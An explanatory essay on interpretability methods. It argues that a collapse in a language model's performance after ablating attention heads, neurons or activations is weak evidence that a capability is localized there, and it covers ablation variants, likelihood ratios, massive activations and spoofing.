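# Why a Collapse Under Ablation Is Weak Evidence That a Capability Has Been Localized

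## Ablation, localization and the inference from one to the other

Ablation, or knockout, is a method for studying what the parts of a neural network do. A researcher disables one part of a trained network, tests the damaged network, and compares its score with the intact network's. The score may hardly change, but if it collapses, researchers often conclude that the capability being tested is located in the disabled part. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a model does from its internal computations, relies heavily on such experiments.

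Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) infer localization from ablation in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. In Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, they set the outputs of as few as five attention heads to zero (a head is a small component, and a large model has thousands). Scores on the targeted capability, such as mathematics, fell by up to 60%, while scores on unrelated tasks mostly held up. They conclude that capability localization is "a general organizational principle of Transformer language models".

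Neuroscientists reasoned this way long before language models existed. In the nineteenth century, Broca and Wernicke linked lost abilities to injured regions of the brain. In the twentieth, Brenda Milner and colleagues studied the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed tissue from his medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus. Researchers inferred that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* says the main strength of such studies is the causal link between damage and deficit. Their main limitation is that researchers can't rule out every other cause of the deficit, such as small strokes before the operation.

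Neural networks don't have that limitation, because a researcher can run the same weights on the same inputs with and without the part, changing nothing else. An ablation can therefore establish whether the damage caused the deficit better than any lesion study could, but it is no better at showing where the ability was. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to the network that connects the thalamus and the cortex, then checked what researchers would have concluded using each customary form of lesion inference. Every form "readily misattributed function to structure". That includes the long-favored double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs one ability and spares a second, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. Lesion effects did reveal which structures contributed to what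 in a simple network with known wiring and a mathematical definition of "function".

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a layer as two additions. If h is the stream as it enters the layer, attention produces h′ = h + Attn(h), and the MLP block then produces h″ = h′ + MLP(h′). They leave out a rescaling step, as most accounts do. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier components have added, and the model predicts the next token from the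 final total.

Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. For each position, a head calculates how much to draw on the other positions it can access, takes a weighted mix of vectors computed from them, and adds the result to the stream. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block handles each position separately. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers between the nonlinear function and the second matrix are the block's neurons. The entries of the matrices in heads and MLP blocks are the weights, which are fixed after training, whereas the outputs of heads, blocks and neurons, called activations, change with the input. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated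 things, some researchers also intervene on a direction, which is a particular combination of many activations.

These units differ greatly in size. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, worked with models of roughly 1 to 4 billion parameters. Most of these models had between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. "A small part of the model" can therefore mean one block out of a few hundred components, even though that block contains thousands of neurons.

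Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can easily ablate one term and leave every other operation running. But the sum is also the input to every later component, so changing one term changes all of those inputs, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting ablations.

### Three ways to disable a component

Later layers always receive some numbers from a component, and none of those numbers means "absent", as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. A researcher who ablates the component therefore has to choose a replacement for its output. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) define a total ablation as one that replaces the component's output A(x) on input x with a value statistically independent of x, while holding the rest of the model fixed. The replacement is independent of x, so it carries no information about the input. Three kinds of total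 ablation are in common use.

- Zero ablation replaces A(x) with a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the average of A(x′) over a set of inputs x′.
- Resample ablation replaces it with A(x′) for one other input x′, drawn at random.

Zero ablation takes a single run on the test input, in which the researcher overwrites the component's output with zeros and lets the later layers run as usual. For mean ablation, the researcher first runs the model over a dataset and averages the component's outputs, then overwrites the output with that average instead. Resample ablation needs one extra run, on a different input, from which the researcher saves the component's activation and pastes it into the run on the test input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) treats all three as variants of patching, which overwrites activations in one run with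 values from somewhere else. In each case the researcher repeats the procedure over many test inputs and reports the change in the score.

For example, suppose a head adds 9, 10 or 11 to some coordinate of the stream, depending on the text. Zero ablation changes this to 0, a value that later layers have never received from that head. Mean ablation changes it to 10 for every text, which removes the differences between texts but keeps the average level. Resample ablation changes it to 9, 10 or 11 at random, which is always a normal value but usually the wrong one for the text. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and the variation around it, so that zero ablation removes both and mean ablation removes only the variation.

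Heimersheim and Nanda note that an activation of zero has no special meaning, which makes mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation. But the mean depends on the inputs used to compute it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If every input is a grammatical English sentence, whatever the component contributes to English grammar in general stays in place. This helps isolate a narrow task, but it also means that "we disabled the head" can describe quite different operations.

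How much the choice matters varies from case to case. For the components that *Through the Looking Glass* identified as necessary to a prediction, the three methods agreed to within seven percentage points. In a pilot experiment for *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, mean ablation hardly told one group of five heads from another. The study went on with zero ablation and read a large drop "only as evidence of necessity under complete removal", which is a careful way to put it. (Li and Janson propose a fourth method, optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant does the least harm.)

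### What "localized" can mean

A capability, in the sense that matters here, is what a model can do on a class of tasks, including what it could do again after a different prompt or a little retraining. When researchers say that they have localized one, they may be making any of four claims, which run from weak to strong:

1. The part contributes to the capability.
2. It contributes to this capability more than to others.
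3. It is the only part that carries the capability.
4. Removing it removes the capability for good.

The order reflects how much a researcher commits to, but it is not a strict chain of implications. For example, a head could be the only component that implements arithmetic and still matter just as much for spelling.

Ablation is well suited to showing that a component contributes. The only precaution needed is a matched control that ablates the same number and type of components, chosen at random, because removing almost anything lowers a network's performance somewhat. Li and Subramani build this control into their measure of necessity. They take the accuracy after the control ablation, subtract the accuracy after ablating the components in question, and divide by the accuracy of the intact model. A positive score means that these components matter more than random ones, but not that they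 matter to this task in particular. In the same study, ablating the heads and blocks identified for one task often hurt another task about as much.

Bair and colleagues try to establish the stronger claim. They define a task-specific head as one whose removal substantially degrades performance on its own task but minimally degrades performance on unrelated tasks, and they test both conditions. In preliminary experiments, they kept the task-specific heads and knocked out most of the others, and performance was quite poor. They write that the heads are "necessary, but not sufficient" and that further critical processing happens elsewhere in the network. So "localization" in their title means that certain heads contribute selectively to a task, not that the model contains, say, a self-contained arithmetic module. Barez and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that researchers can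 find a real causal pathway but miss others that produce the same behavior, and it is then hard to tell whether the pathway they found would have been enough.

Whether a capability is gone for good depends on how the model responds to other prompts and to future training. An ablation experiment measures a model with fixed weights on a fixed test, so it cannot establish permanent removal without a further experiment. The word "removal" can obscure this limit. Bair and colleagues distinguish their work from unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge reliably, and explain that they damage the model only to locate things. In the same survey of related work, they also say that ablating the heads enables "targeted capability removal or modification". Their experiments show removal in the sense of a lower score while the heads are off, but they did not test whether the model could easily regain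 the capability.

### The inference and its weak premise

Let S stand for the ablated part. Written out, the usual reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Ablating S makes the capability collapse.
2. If the capability were not in S, ablating S would not make it collapse.
3. So the capability is in S.

The argument is valid. Its first premise is a measurement, and with a decent test set there is seldom much reason to doubt it. The second premise is weaker, and papers rarely state it, let alone defend it. Performance can collapse when S is ablated even if the capability is not in S. S may supply something that every task needs, or it may be one link in a process that runs through much of the network. The replacement value may disrupt later layers. The damage may be general, but the researcher looked at only one task. Or the model may still be able to do the task but not show it under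 that prompt.

A toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda is a counterexample to the second premise. In this circuit, component C gives the right output only if components A and B both work. Ablating A makes the behavior fail, so by the reasoning above the capability is in A. Ablating B also makes it fail, so the capability is in B. Both experiments are sound, and the conclusions are compatible if they mean only that A and B contribute, but they contradict each other if they mean that one component alone carries the capability.

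Before surgeons remove brain tissue to treat epilepsy or a tumor, they may stimulate a site electrically, which works as a temporary lesion, and spare the site if the patient develops a symptom such as trouble speaking. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* warns that sparing this one site does not guarantee that the patient will keep the ability when the surgeon cuts somewhere else. Predicting that requires knowing all the sites on which the ability depends. According to *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy*, if a lesion of X impairs Y, then lesioning X is sufficient to cause the impairment. This leaves open how much of Y happens in X.

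Ablation can also improve a model's performance. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for sets of at most three heads whose removal improves a model. In the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, they found a set whose removal raised accuracy on unseen arithmetic problems from 70.4% to 83.5%. If a fall in the score showed that arithmetic was in the removed heads, a rise should show that an inability to do arithmetic was in them, which makes little sense. Both results are better read as measuring the effect of an intervention. Nguyen and colleagues say that their own ablations do not reveal what the removed heads compute.

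### How far a collapse should move a belief

None of this makes a collapse worthless as evidence. Probability theory offers a standard measure of how much it is worth, the likelihood ratio:

P(collapse | localized) / P(collapse | not localized)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing a collapse if the capability is in S, divided by the probability of seeing one if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds that the capability is in S by this ratio gives the odds after the experiment. If the ratio is 1, the collapse leaves the odds unchanged.

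The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance, before the experiment, that a capability is in some set of heads. If it is, ablating them causes a collapse with probability 0.95. (The remaining 0.05 allows for self-repair, in which later components compensate for the ablated ones.) If it is not, ablating them still causes a collapse with probability 0.6, for any of the rival reasons. Out of 1,000 such cases, the capability is in the ablated heads in 100, and 95 of these collapse. Of the other 900, 540 also collapse. The capability is therefore in the ablated heads in 95 of the 635 collapses, so a collapse raises the researcher's estimate only from 10% to about 15%.

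Now suppose the researcher also tests other tasks and finds a selective collapse, with the target capability gone and the rest intact. If this result has a probability of 0.8 when the capability is in S and 0.05 when it is not, the same 1,000 cases give 80 true positives and 45 false positives.

| | Collapse on the target task | Selective collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if localized | 0.95 | 0.80 |
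| Probability if not localized | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 1.6 | 16 |
| Belief after the result (10% before) | about 15% | about 64% |

On the scale in Raftery (1996), a ratio between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention". A ratio of 16 counts as positive evidence, and strong evidence begins at 20.

The selective collapse is less likely than the plain one even when the capability is in S, but it is ten times stronger as evidence, entirely because the denominator is smaller. The numerator cannot exceed 1, so with a denominator of 0.6 the ratio cannot exceed about 1.7, however dramatic the collapse and however sure the researcher is that a true localization would produce one. To raise the belief from 10% to 50%, the researcher would have to reduce the denominator to roughly 0.1.

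The likelihood ratio is close to 1 for some parts of a network. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that masking selected neurons in two models that process images and text raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at least a thousandfold. A model in that state will fail any test that requires it to write a sensible sentence, so the score would have collapsed whichever capability a researcher had set out to find.

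The way researchers choose S also pushes the bottom number up. Bair and colleagues run a model many times, switching off a different random set of heads each time. They then fit a regression that estimates each head's effect on the score, with a penalty that drives most effects to zero, and select the heads with the most negative effects. This can take up to 50 times fewer runs than testing the heads one by one. But because the method looks for the heads whose removal does the most damage to a task, a collapse is much less surprising than it would be after ablating heads chosen for other reasons. The group selects its heads for mathematics on 100 problems and reports results on full datasets, which guards against a fluke of the sample but not against selecting heads that mathematics depends on without being located in them.

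If ablating the heads causes a collapse on one mathematics benchmark because they supply something general, it will very probably cause a collapse on the next for the same reason, so the second collapse adds almost no evidence. Two results with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 each would give a combined ratio of about 2.5 only if they were independent.

Finally, the 0.05 in the example depends on what "localized" means. If the claim is that S contributes more to this capability than to others, a selective collapse is nearly what the claim means, and 0.05 may even be too high. If the claim is that S alone carries the capability, 0.5 would be easier to defend, because ablating any dedicated link in a long arithmetic circuit would ruin arithmetic and leave other capabilities intact. Using 0.5 lowers the ratio to 1.6 and the belief to about 15%, the same as for a plain collapse.

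## Parts a model needs that do not hold the capability

Components that work one after another raise the same problem as the two in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. Suppose component A works out the sum in a word problem and passes it to component B, which turns it into digits. Ablating either one lowers the score from, say, 90% to 0, so the usual inference would place the whole capability in each. If ten components worked in sequence this way, the same inference would place the whole capability in each of the ten.

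For the same reason, the size of a drop doesn't measure a part's share of the work. If it did, A and B would each have a share of 100%, even if A does something hard and B something trivial.

At least A and B both do a step of the task. A component can also be indispensable without doing any step at all.

### The radio argument

The psychologist Richard Gregory explained this with a radio, in his 1961 chapter "The brain as an engineering problem" and again in an interview for Web of Stories. If someone takes a part out of a radio, the radio may howl, but that doesn't make the part "a suppressor for howling". Gregory thought many neurologists made this mistake when they saw a symptom after the loss of brain tissue and concluded that the tissue had been preventing it. Removing a part leaves "a modified total system", in which every other part works differently because its surroundings have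 changed. An ablation score likewise describes the ablated model, and it takes a further argument to establish what the part did in the intact one.

Philosophers draw a related distinction between a cause and a background condition. A match needs both striking and oxygen to light, yet people call the striking the cause and the oxygen a condition. John Stuart Mill thought this choice arbitrary because he took the real cause to be the whole set of conditions. Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), tied the choice to what is normal, so oxygen leaking into a factory that normally excludes it would count as the cause of a fire. Ablation can't distinguish a cause from a condition, because it tests only whether the outcome survives without a factor, and removing either the striking or the oxygen prevents the flame.

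James Woodward, a philosopher of science, compares a radio's power switch with its tuning dial. Both affect what comes out of the speaker, but only the dial determines which station plays. This distinction suggests an experiment for a network's components. If a component carries out part of a computation, its output should differ between inputs, and the model's answer should depend on those differences. If the component only keeps the system running, a researcher should be able to fix its output at the usual value without harming performance.

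### Collapse from a handful of neurons

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters for the smallest set of neurons whose ablation would cripple each model.

Their search has two stages. First, they feed the model a 30-token passage, add random noise to the vectors that represent it, and record how much each neuron's activation changes. They repeat this 100 times and rank the neurons by average absolute change. Second, they set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, measuring perplexity each time and stopping when it has risen at least tenfold. This search is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a neuron it has already added.

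The search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons, depending on the model. Most of these neurons were in the first or last few layers, in the down-projection, the matrix that writes an MLP block's result back to the residual stream.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 3 | 18.2 | 1.8 million |
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 10.0 | 6 × 10²¹ |
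| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.9 | 1.5 million |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.4 | 101 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3 | 7.9 | 22,100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.2 | 22,400 |

The perplexity rise of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" occurred in Gemma-7B, not in the 72-billion-parameter model that the abstract mentions in the same sentence. Perplexity in the larger model rose by a factor of about 2,000, which is still a complete breakdown.

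The model breaks down suddenly as more neurons are masked. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and tracked the probability of "Paris" as the next token. It was 0.74 with one neuron masked and 0.46 with two, and "Paris" was still the most likely token in both cases. With three masked, the probability was 0.000005, 30,697 other tokens ranked higher, and the model answered this and every other sample question with a row of backslashes.

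Qin and colleagues conclude that these neurons "control core language processing functions". The effect is real, since masking the same number of random neurons did almost nothing. But it does not show that a model's language ability sits in three neurons, and several of the study's own results are evidence against that.

In Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues masked every combination of the four critical neurons that the search had found. Masking one neuron at a time raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and the four separate increases add up to less than 2 points. Masking any three left perplexity below 25, but masking all four raised it to 1.6 million. A researcher who masked the neurons one after another, keeping the earlier ones masked, would see the collapse at the fourth, whichever neuron that was, and might well attribute the capability to that neuron.

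The level of perplexity is also informative. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens) )

so a model that knows nothing and gives each of V tokens the probability 1/V has a perplexity of exactly V. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. At 1.5 million, the damaged Llama-3-8B is more than ten times worse than blind guessing, and Gemma-7B is worse by a far larger factor. Losing knowledge of language would bring a model down to guessing. To do worse, it has to put its confidence in the wrong tokens, so something is actively disrupting the output.

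A third result comes from multiplying the critical neurons' activations by various factors instead of only setting them to zero. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activations raised perplexity from 5.5 to 6.1, and zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million, but reversing their sign raised it to only 26. If these neurons carried linguistic content, reversing their sign should be about as harmful as zeroing them, and perhaps worse. Instead, the model mostly keeps working as long as the activations are large, even with the wrong sign.

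Finally, the critical neurons have no apparent connection to any particular content. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the search found the same three neurons with each of 16 texts in five languages. In three of the largest models, masking the critical neurons reduced scores on all seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, to exactly zero. A model that can no longer write a sentence will fail all of these tests, so the seven zeros are close to being one observation.

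### Massive activations and attention sinks

The function of such neurons is probably connected with the unusually large activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) described in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA-2-7B, a handful of numbers in the residual stream are about 10,000 times larger than the typical one. They always occupy the same two coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and appear only at the first token and at the first period or line break. They also hardly vary with the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141.

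Sun, Chen and colleagues then ablated the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. They set the activations either to zero or to their average over ordinary web text, and let the rest of the model run as usual.

| | LLaMA-2-7B perplexity | LLaMA-2-7B accuracy | LLaMA-2-13B perplexity | LLaMA-2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
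| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Accuracy here is the mean over five question-answering tests, on which guessing would score about 40%. Setting the massive activations to zero therefore destroys the model's performance, while setting them to a constant has no measurable effect. These activations can't be where the model works out an answer, because they don't depend on the question.

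A model needs them because of two features of the transformer. One is the rescaling step before each attention and MLP block. It divides every coordinate of the stream's vector by the vector's root mean square and multiplies the result by a learned weight:

n_j = w_j · x_j / √(mean of x²)

If a vector has 4,096 coordinates and two of them are about 2,557 and −1,507, its root mean square is about 46. Normalization divides every coordinate by that number, so an ordinary value of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004, leaving aside the learned weights. The first token's normalized vector is therefore nearly the same whatever the token was. If a researcher sets the two large values to zero, the divisor becomes much smaller, and every later layer receives a vector unlike any it received from that position in training.

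An attention head's weights over the available positions must also sum to one. When no position holds useful information, the head in practice puts most of its attention on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. Because the sink's vector is almost constant, the head adds nearly the same vector everywhere.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early MLP blocks add the huge values to the residual stream, where they persist through the middle layers until a few late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. In each of the seven models they tested, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary triggered this sequence when they came first. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) provides causal evidence for the link to attention. Removing what the first MLP block adds at the first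 token of LLaMA 3 8B prevented sinks from forming in any layer.

Massive activations appear even when the input isn't language. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found them after feeding Llama-3.2-1B strings of random tokens. They traced these activations to one coordinate, number 894, of the input to an early MLP block. They then gave that block vectors of random numbers. The block produced massive activations when the largest number was in coordinate 894, but not when it was in either of two other coordinates.

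A model can be good at language without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. The standard design reached a perplexity of 10.1, with activations of up to 3,818. A design with extra rescaling steps reached 10.0, and its activations peaked at 92. Another, which let each attention head turn down its own output, also reached 10.0 and had almost no attention sinks. So a model trained in the standard way depends on these activations, even though the capability doesn't require them.

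Attention sinks may do more than keep the system running. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sinks help some heads concentrate on nearby words, and that models trained to predict only tokens far into a text form many fewer sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing sinks entirely makes a model worse, but weakening them moderately makes it better. Sinks therefore contribute to how a model processes text in general, but have little to do with any one capability.

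It isn't certain that the critical neurons are the ones that create and cancel massive activations. Qin and colleagues leave the connection to attention sinks open. They argue that the critical neurons aren't mere "scale outliers" because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision, but this result only rules out rounding errors and doesn't rule out large activations. A more serious objection to the link with massive activations is that ranking neurons by activation size failed to find the critical ones in three of the largest models.

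On the other hand, *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* ranked the neurons of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reads images as well as text, by size alone and found four whose removal destroys the model, two in the second layer and two in the second-to-last. LLaVA-1.5's language component descends from LLaMA-2-7B, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-7B creates and cancels its massive activations, which occupy two coordinates, in those same layers. Together with the sign-reversal result, this match makes the identification likely, at least for this family of models.

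### The "core linguistic region" of LLaMA-2

In an earlier study, *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues went further and named a region. They continued training LLaMA-2 models on six languages separately and looked for the parameters that changed least in all six, reasoning that parameters encoding the rules common to human languages should not need to change. Perturbing the 3% of parameters that had changed least raised LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity above 25,000 in every one of 30 languages. Perturbing the same number of random parameters raised its English perplexity only from 8.4 to 8.7.

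They then narrowed the damage down to a single number. In LLaMA-2-13B, they took the rescaling step at the start of the second layer and reset its learned weight for coordinate 2100 to 1, the value it had before training. Perplexity rose from 5.865 to 83,224. Resetting the weight for coordinate 2800 or 4200 made no difference, and neither did resetting coordinate 2100 one layer earlier. (Other researchers have since found single "super weights" in down-projections that do comparable damage.)

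The case for a linguistic region is stronger than the single weight alone suggests. Zhao and colleagues chose the region by a criterion that didn't depend on the effects of damaging it. They compared it with controls of equal size, and the effect extended to 24 languages they hadn't used to select the region. They also retrained the damaged model on Chinese text alone. When they froze the damaged parameters, Chinese recovered after 50,000 samples, but English perplexity was still 1,276. When they let those parameters change, 2,000 Chinese samples brought English perplexity back to 13.9, about the level of an undamaged model. They infer that the region encodes general linguistic rules, which the model can relearn from one language and use in another.

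The retraining result fits a different explanation at least as well. Chinese text can't have retaught the model English words and idioms, so nearly everything it knew about English must have survived outside the damaged region. The training repaired something that both languages need and that a model can relearn very quickly. That might be general grammar, but it might also be a few badly set scales. The speed favors the scales, given that LLaMA-2 was originally trained on two trillion tokens. With the damaged parameters frozen, the model would have to compensate with other parameters, and adjustments fitted to Chinese text could easily fail on English.

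Zhao and colleagues selected the region by measuring each parameter's change as a proportion of its original value, and large parameters tend to change less by that measure. The region may therefore contain unusually large weights. If it does, the random parameters used as a control match it in number but not in size.

The single weight is easier to judge. It is one number, and putting it back restores the model completely, so the grammar and vocabulary of 30 languages must have been in the other 13 billion parameters all along. Its location also suggests what it is for. Zhao and colleagues found two coordinates of LLaMA-2-13B that did far more damage than any others, 2100 and 4743. These are the two coordinates in which Sun, Chen and colleagues found that model's massive activations, and they note the match for 2100 themselves. (The massive activations first appear two layers after the weight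 in question, so exactly how resetting it causes the collapse is still unclear.)

Massive activations also occur in networks that process no language. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in DINOv2, which was trained only on images. In the image half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, setting the two largest activations to zero sharply reduced accuracy at recognizing objects, but setting them to their average values barely changed it. These two activations would count as a core visual region under the reasoning used to identify the "core linguistic region".

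Zhao and colleagues judged linguistic competence by perplexity, which rises no matter what has gone wrong in the model. A model that had lost only its grammar might still produce relevant words in the wrong order. When they multiplied the weight for coordinate 2100 by four and asked LLaMA-2-13B to continue a sentence about the location of Fudan University, it produced fragments such as "tete tett ten ten" and mentioned neither Shanghai nor universities.

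## Losing information versus feeding the network a wrong value

When Sun, Chen and colleagues overwrote the massive activations of LLaMA-2-7B with one constant, the model's performance collapsed. When they used a different constant, its performance was unharmed. Neither constant carried information about the text, so lost information can't explain the difference.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information about the particular input that the component's output carried and later layers use. Spoofing is harm done by the replacement value. The value may normally go with a different input, so that the model answers as if it had received that input. Or it may conflict with the output of the remaining components and put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, so training has not taught them to produce sensible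 results from it.

Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs and two labels, which relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. Without that component's information, the sensible output is a probability of 0.5 for each label, which gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69. If a researcher instead replaces the component's value with its value from the other input, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

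Researchers more often describe this problem as activations going "out of distribution", or outside the range that occurred in training. Li and Janson find that description too imprecise. A neuron's value usually follows almost exactly from the values of other neurons in its layer, so changing any one value produces a combination the model has never had. If that were enough to invalidate an ablation, hardly any would be valid. The description also doesn't cover the classifier, which breaks down on an ordinary value.

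### A worked example

Suppose a later unit computes y = 5(a − 10), where a is the output of the component under study. On half of the inputs a is 9, and on the other half it is 11, so y is −5 or +5.

Mean ablation sets a to 10 and y to 0, which removes the signal but changes nothing else. Zero ablation sets y to −50, ten times the size of any normal value, and disturbs every component that reads y. The table gives the average squared error in y for these and two other replacements.

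| Replacement for a | Resulting y | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (10) | 0 | 25 |
| Resample (9 or 11 at random) | right half the time | 50 |
| Swap (9 for 11, 11 for 9) | always the wrong sign | 100 |
| Zero | −50 | 2,525 |

Losing the signal costs 25. Everything above that is spoofing, which makes up half the damage from resampling and 99% of the damage from zeroing. (The swap doesn't even remove the information, since y still depends on the input, with its sign reversed.)

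The extra 2,500 from zeroing is 25 × 10², so it depends on the component's average level, not on the information it carries. If a were 10 on every input, it would carry no information, but zeroing it would still cause an error of 2,500. The massive activations are nearly a real example of this.

The mean isn't always harmless either. Li and Janson show that it is the best constant if the later computation is linear and the loss is squared error. That holds for y, but much of a transformer is nonlinear. Suppose another unit computes z = (a − 10)². This is 1 whether a is 9 or 11, so z doesn't depend on the signal. But mean ablation sets a to 10, which changes z to 0, a value it never normally takes. Setting a to 9 would leave z at 1.

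### The least harmful constant

Because the harmless value depends on the rest of the network, Li and Janson search for it. Their optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here X is a random input from the task, M(X) is the intact model's prediction, and M(X, a) is its prediction with the component's output fixed at a. L measures how far apart the two predictions are, and E is the average over inputs, so a* is the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, keeping the model's weights fixed.

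They prove that no replacement independent of the input can do less damage. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the output is replaced with the constant a, and let A be any replacement value, fixed or random, that is independent of the input X.

1. Given that A has turned out to be some particular a, the expected loss is g(a). Because of the independence, knowing A doesn't change which inputs to expect.
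2. The method's total damage is therefore the average of g(A) over the possible values of A.
3. By definition, g(a) is at least g(a*) for every a, and an average can't be lower than its smallest possible term. So the damage is at least g(a*).

The first step would fail if the replacement depended on the input, because the replacement could then beat the bound by restoring the original output.

If another method does more damage than g(a*), the excess comes from spoofing rather than missing information, because the optimal constant carries no information about the input either. The total damage from spoofing may be larger than this excess, since even the optimal constant can do some harm, and gradient descent may not reach the optimal constant.

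### How much of the damage is spoofing

Li and Janson measured this in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name, "John". They ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks separately.

| Replacement | Average damage (loss) | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this, median component |
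|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

So for the median component, at least 89% of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing. With mean ablation, the figure was still about two thirds.

The gap between ablation methods is larger in the averages than in the medians. Average damage under optimal ablation was only 6% of the average under zeroing and 9% of the average under mean ablation. Components whose ablation does a lot of damage affect an average more than a median, so spoofing seems to make up an especially large share of the damage for those components, which are the ones a researcher would pick out as important.

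Li and Janson also did not ablate the first position in each prompt, which always holds the same padding token. Zeroing a head's output at every position could do additional harm by disrupting an attention sink. The 11.1% figure may therefore make zero ablation look better than it is in ordinary use.

Zeroing also changes which components look important. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as a reference, which replaces a component's value with its value on a nearly identical sentence with different, randomly chosen names. The component rankings correlated with this reference at 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

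The gap persists when a researcher ablates most of the model at once. For circuits that kept 1,000 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, ablating the rest with optimal constants did 62% less damage than mean ablation and 88% less than resampling. Resampling did relatively little damage on a second task, where all prompts share one template. In the names task, the sentences differ in structure, so a resampled output often comes from an unrelated word. This difference between the tasks is further evidence that the mismatch itself does harm.

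These single-component effects are all far smaller than a collapse, so they don't justify applying the 11.1% to a large model that has lost 40 points on a mathematics test. But if zeroing can do nine times the damage of an equally uninformative constant, a collapse under zeroing is more likely even when the capability is somewhere else. That raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio and weakens the evidence for localization.

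An easy first check is to repeat the ablation with the mean. If the collapse disappears, as it did for the massive activations, lost information wasn't the cause. If the collapse persists, ablating with the optimal constant is a harder test. A drop near zero under optimal ablation means that a fixed value serves the task as well as the component's real output, so the component supplies no information that the task needs. That conclusion is much firmer than any that follows from a large drop.

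### Tests on other models

GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case for zeroing. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of the units most closely tied to various points of grammar. The drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, 0.766 in Gemma and only 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations were very close to zero in the first five but often well away from zero in GPT-2, so the pattern fits the toy example. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because the study describes its replacement value as one average over all units in all layers. When that average is about 0.0001, mean and zero ablation are practically the same, and individual units could still have large averages that cancel out.

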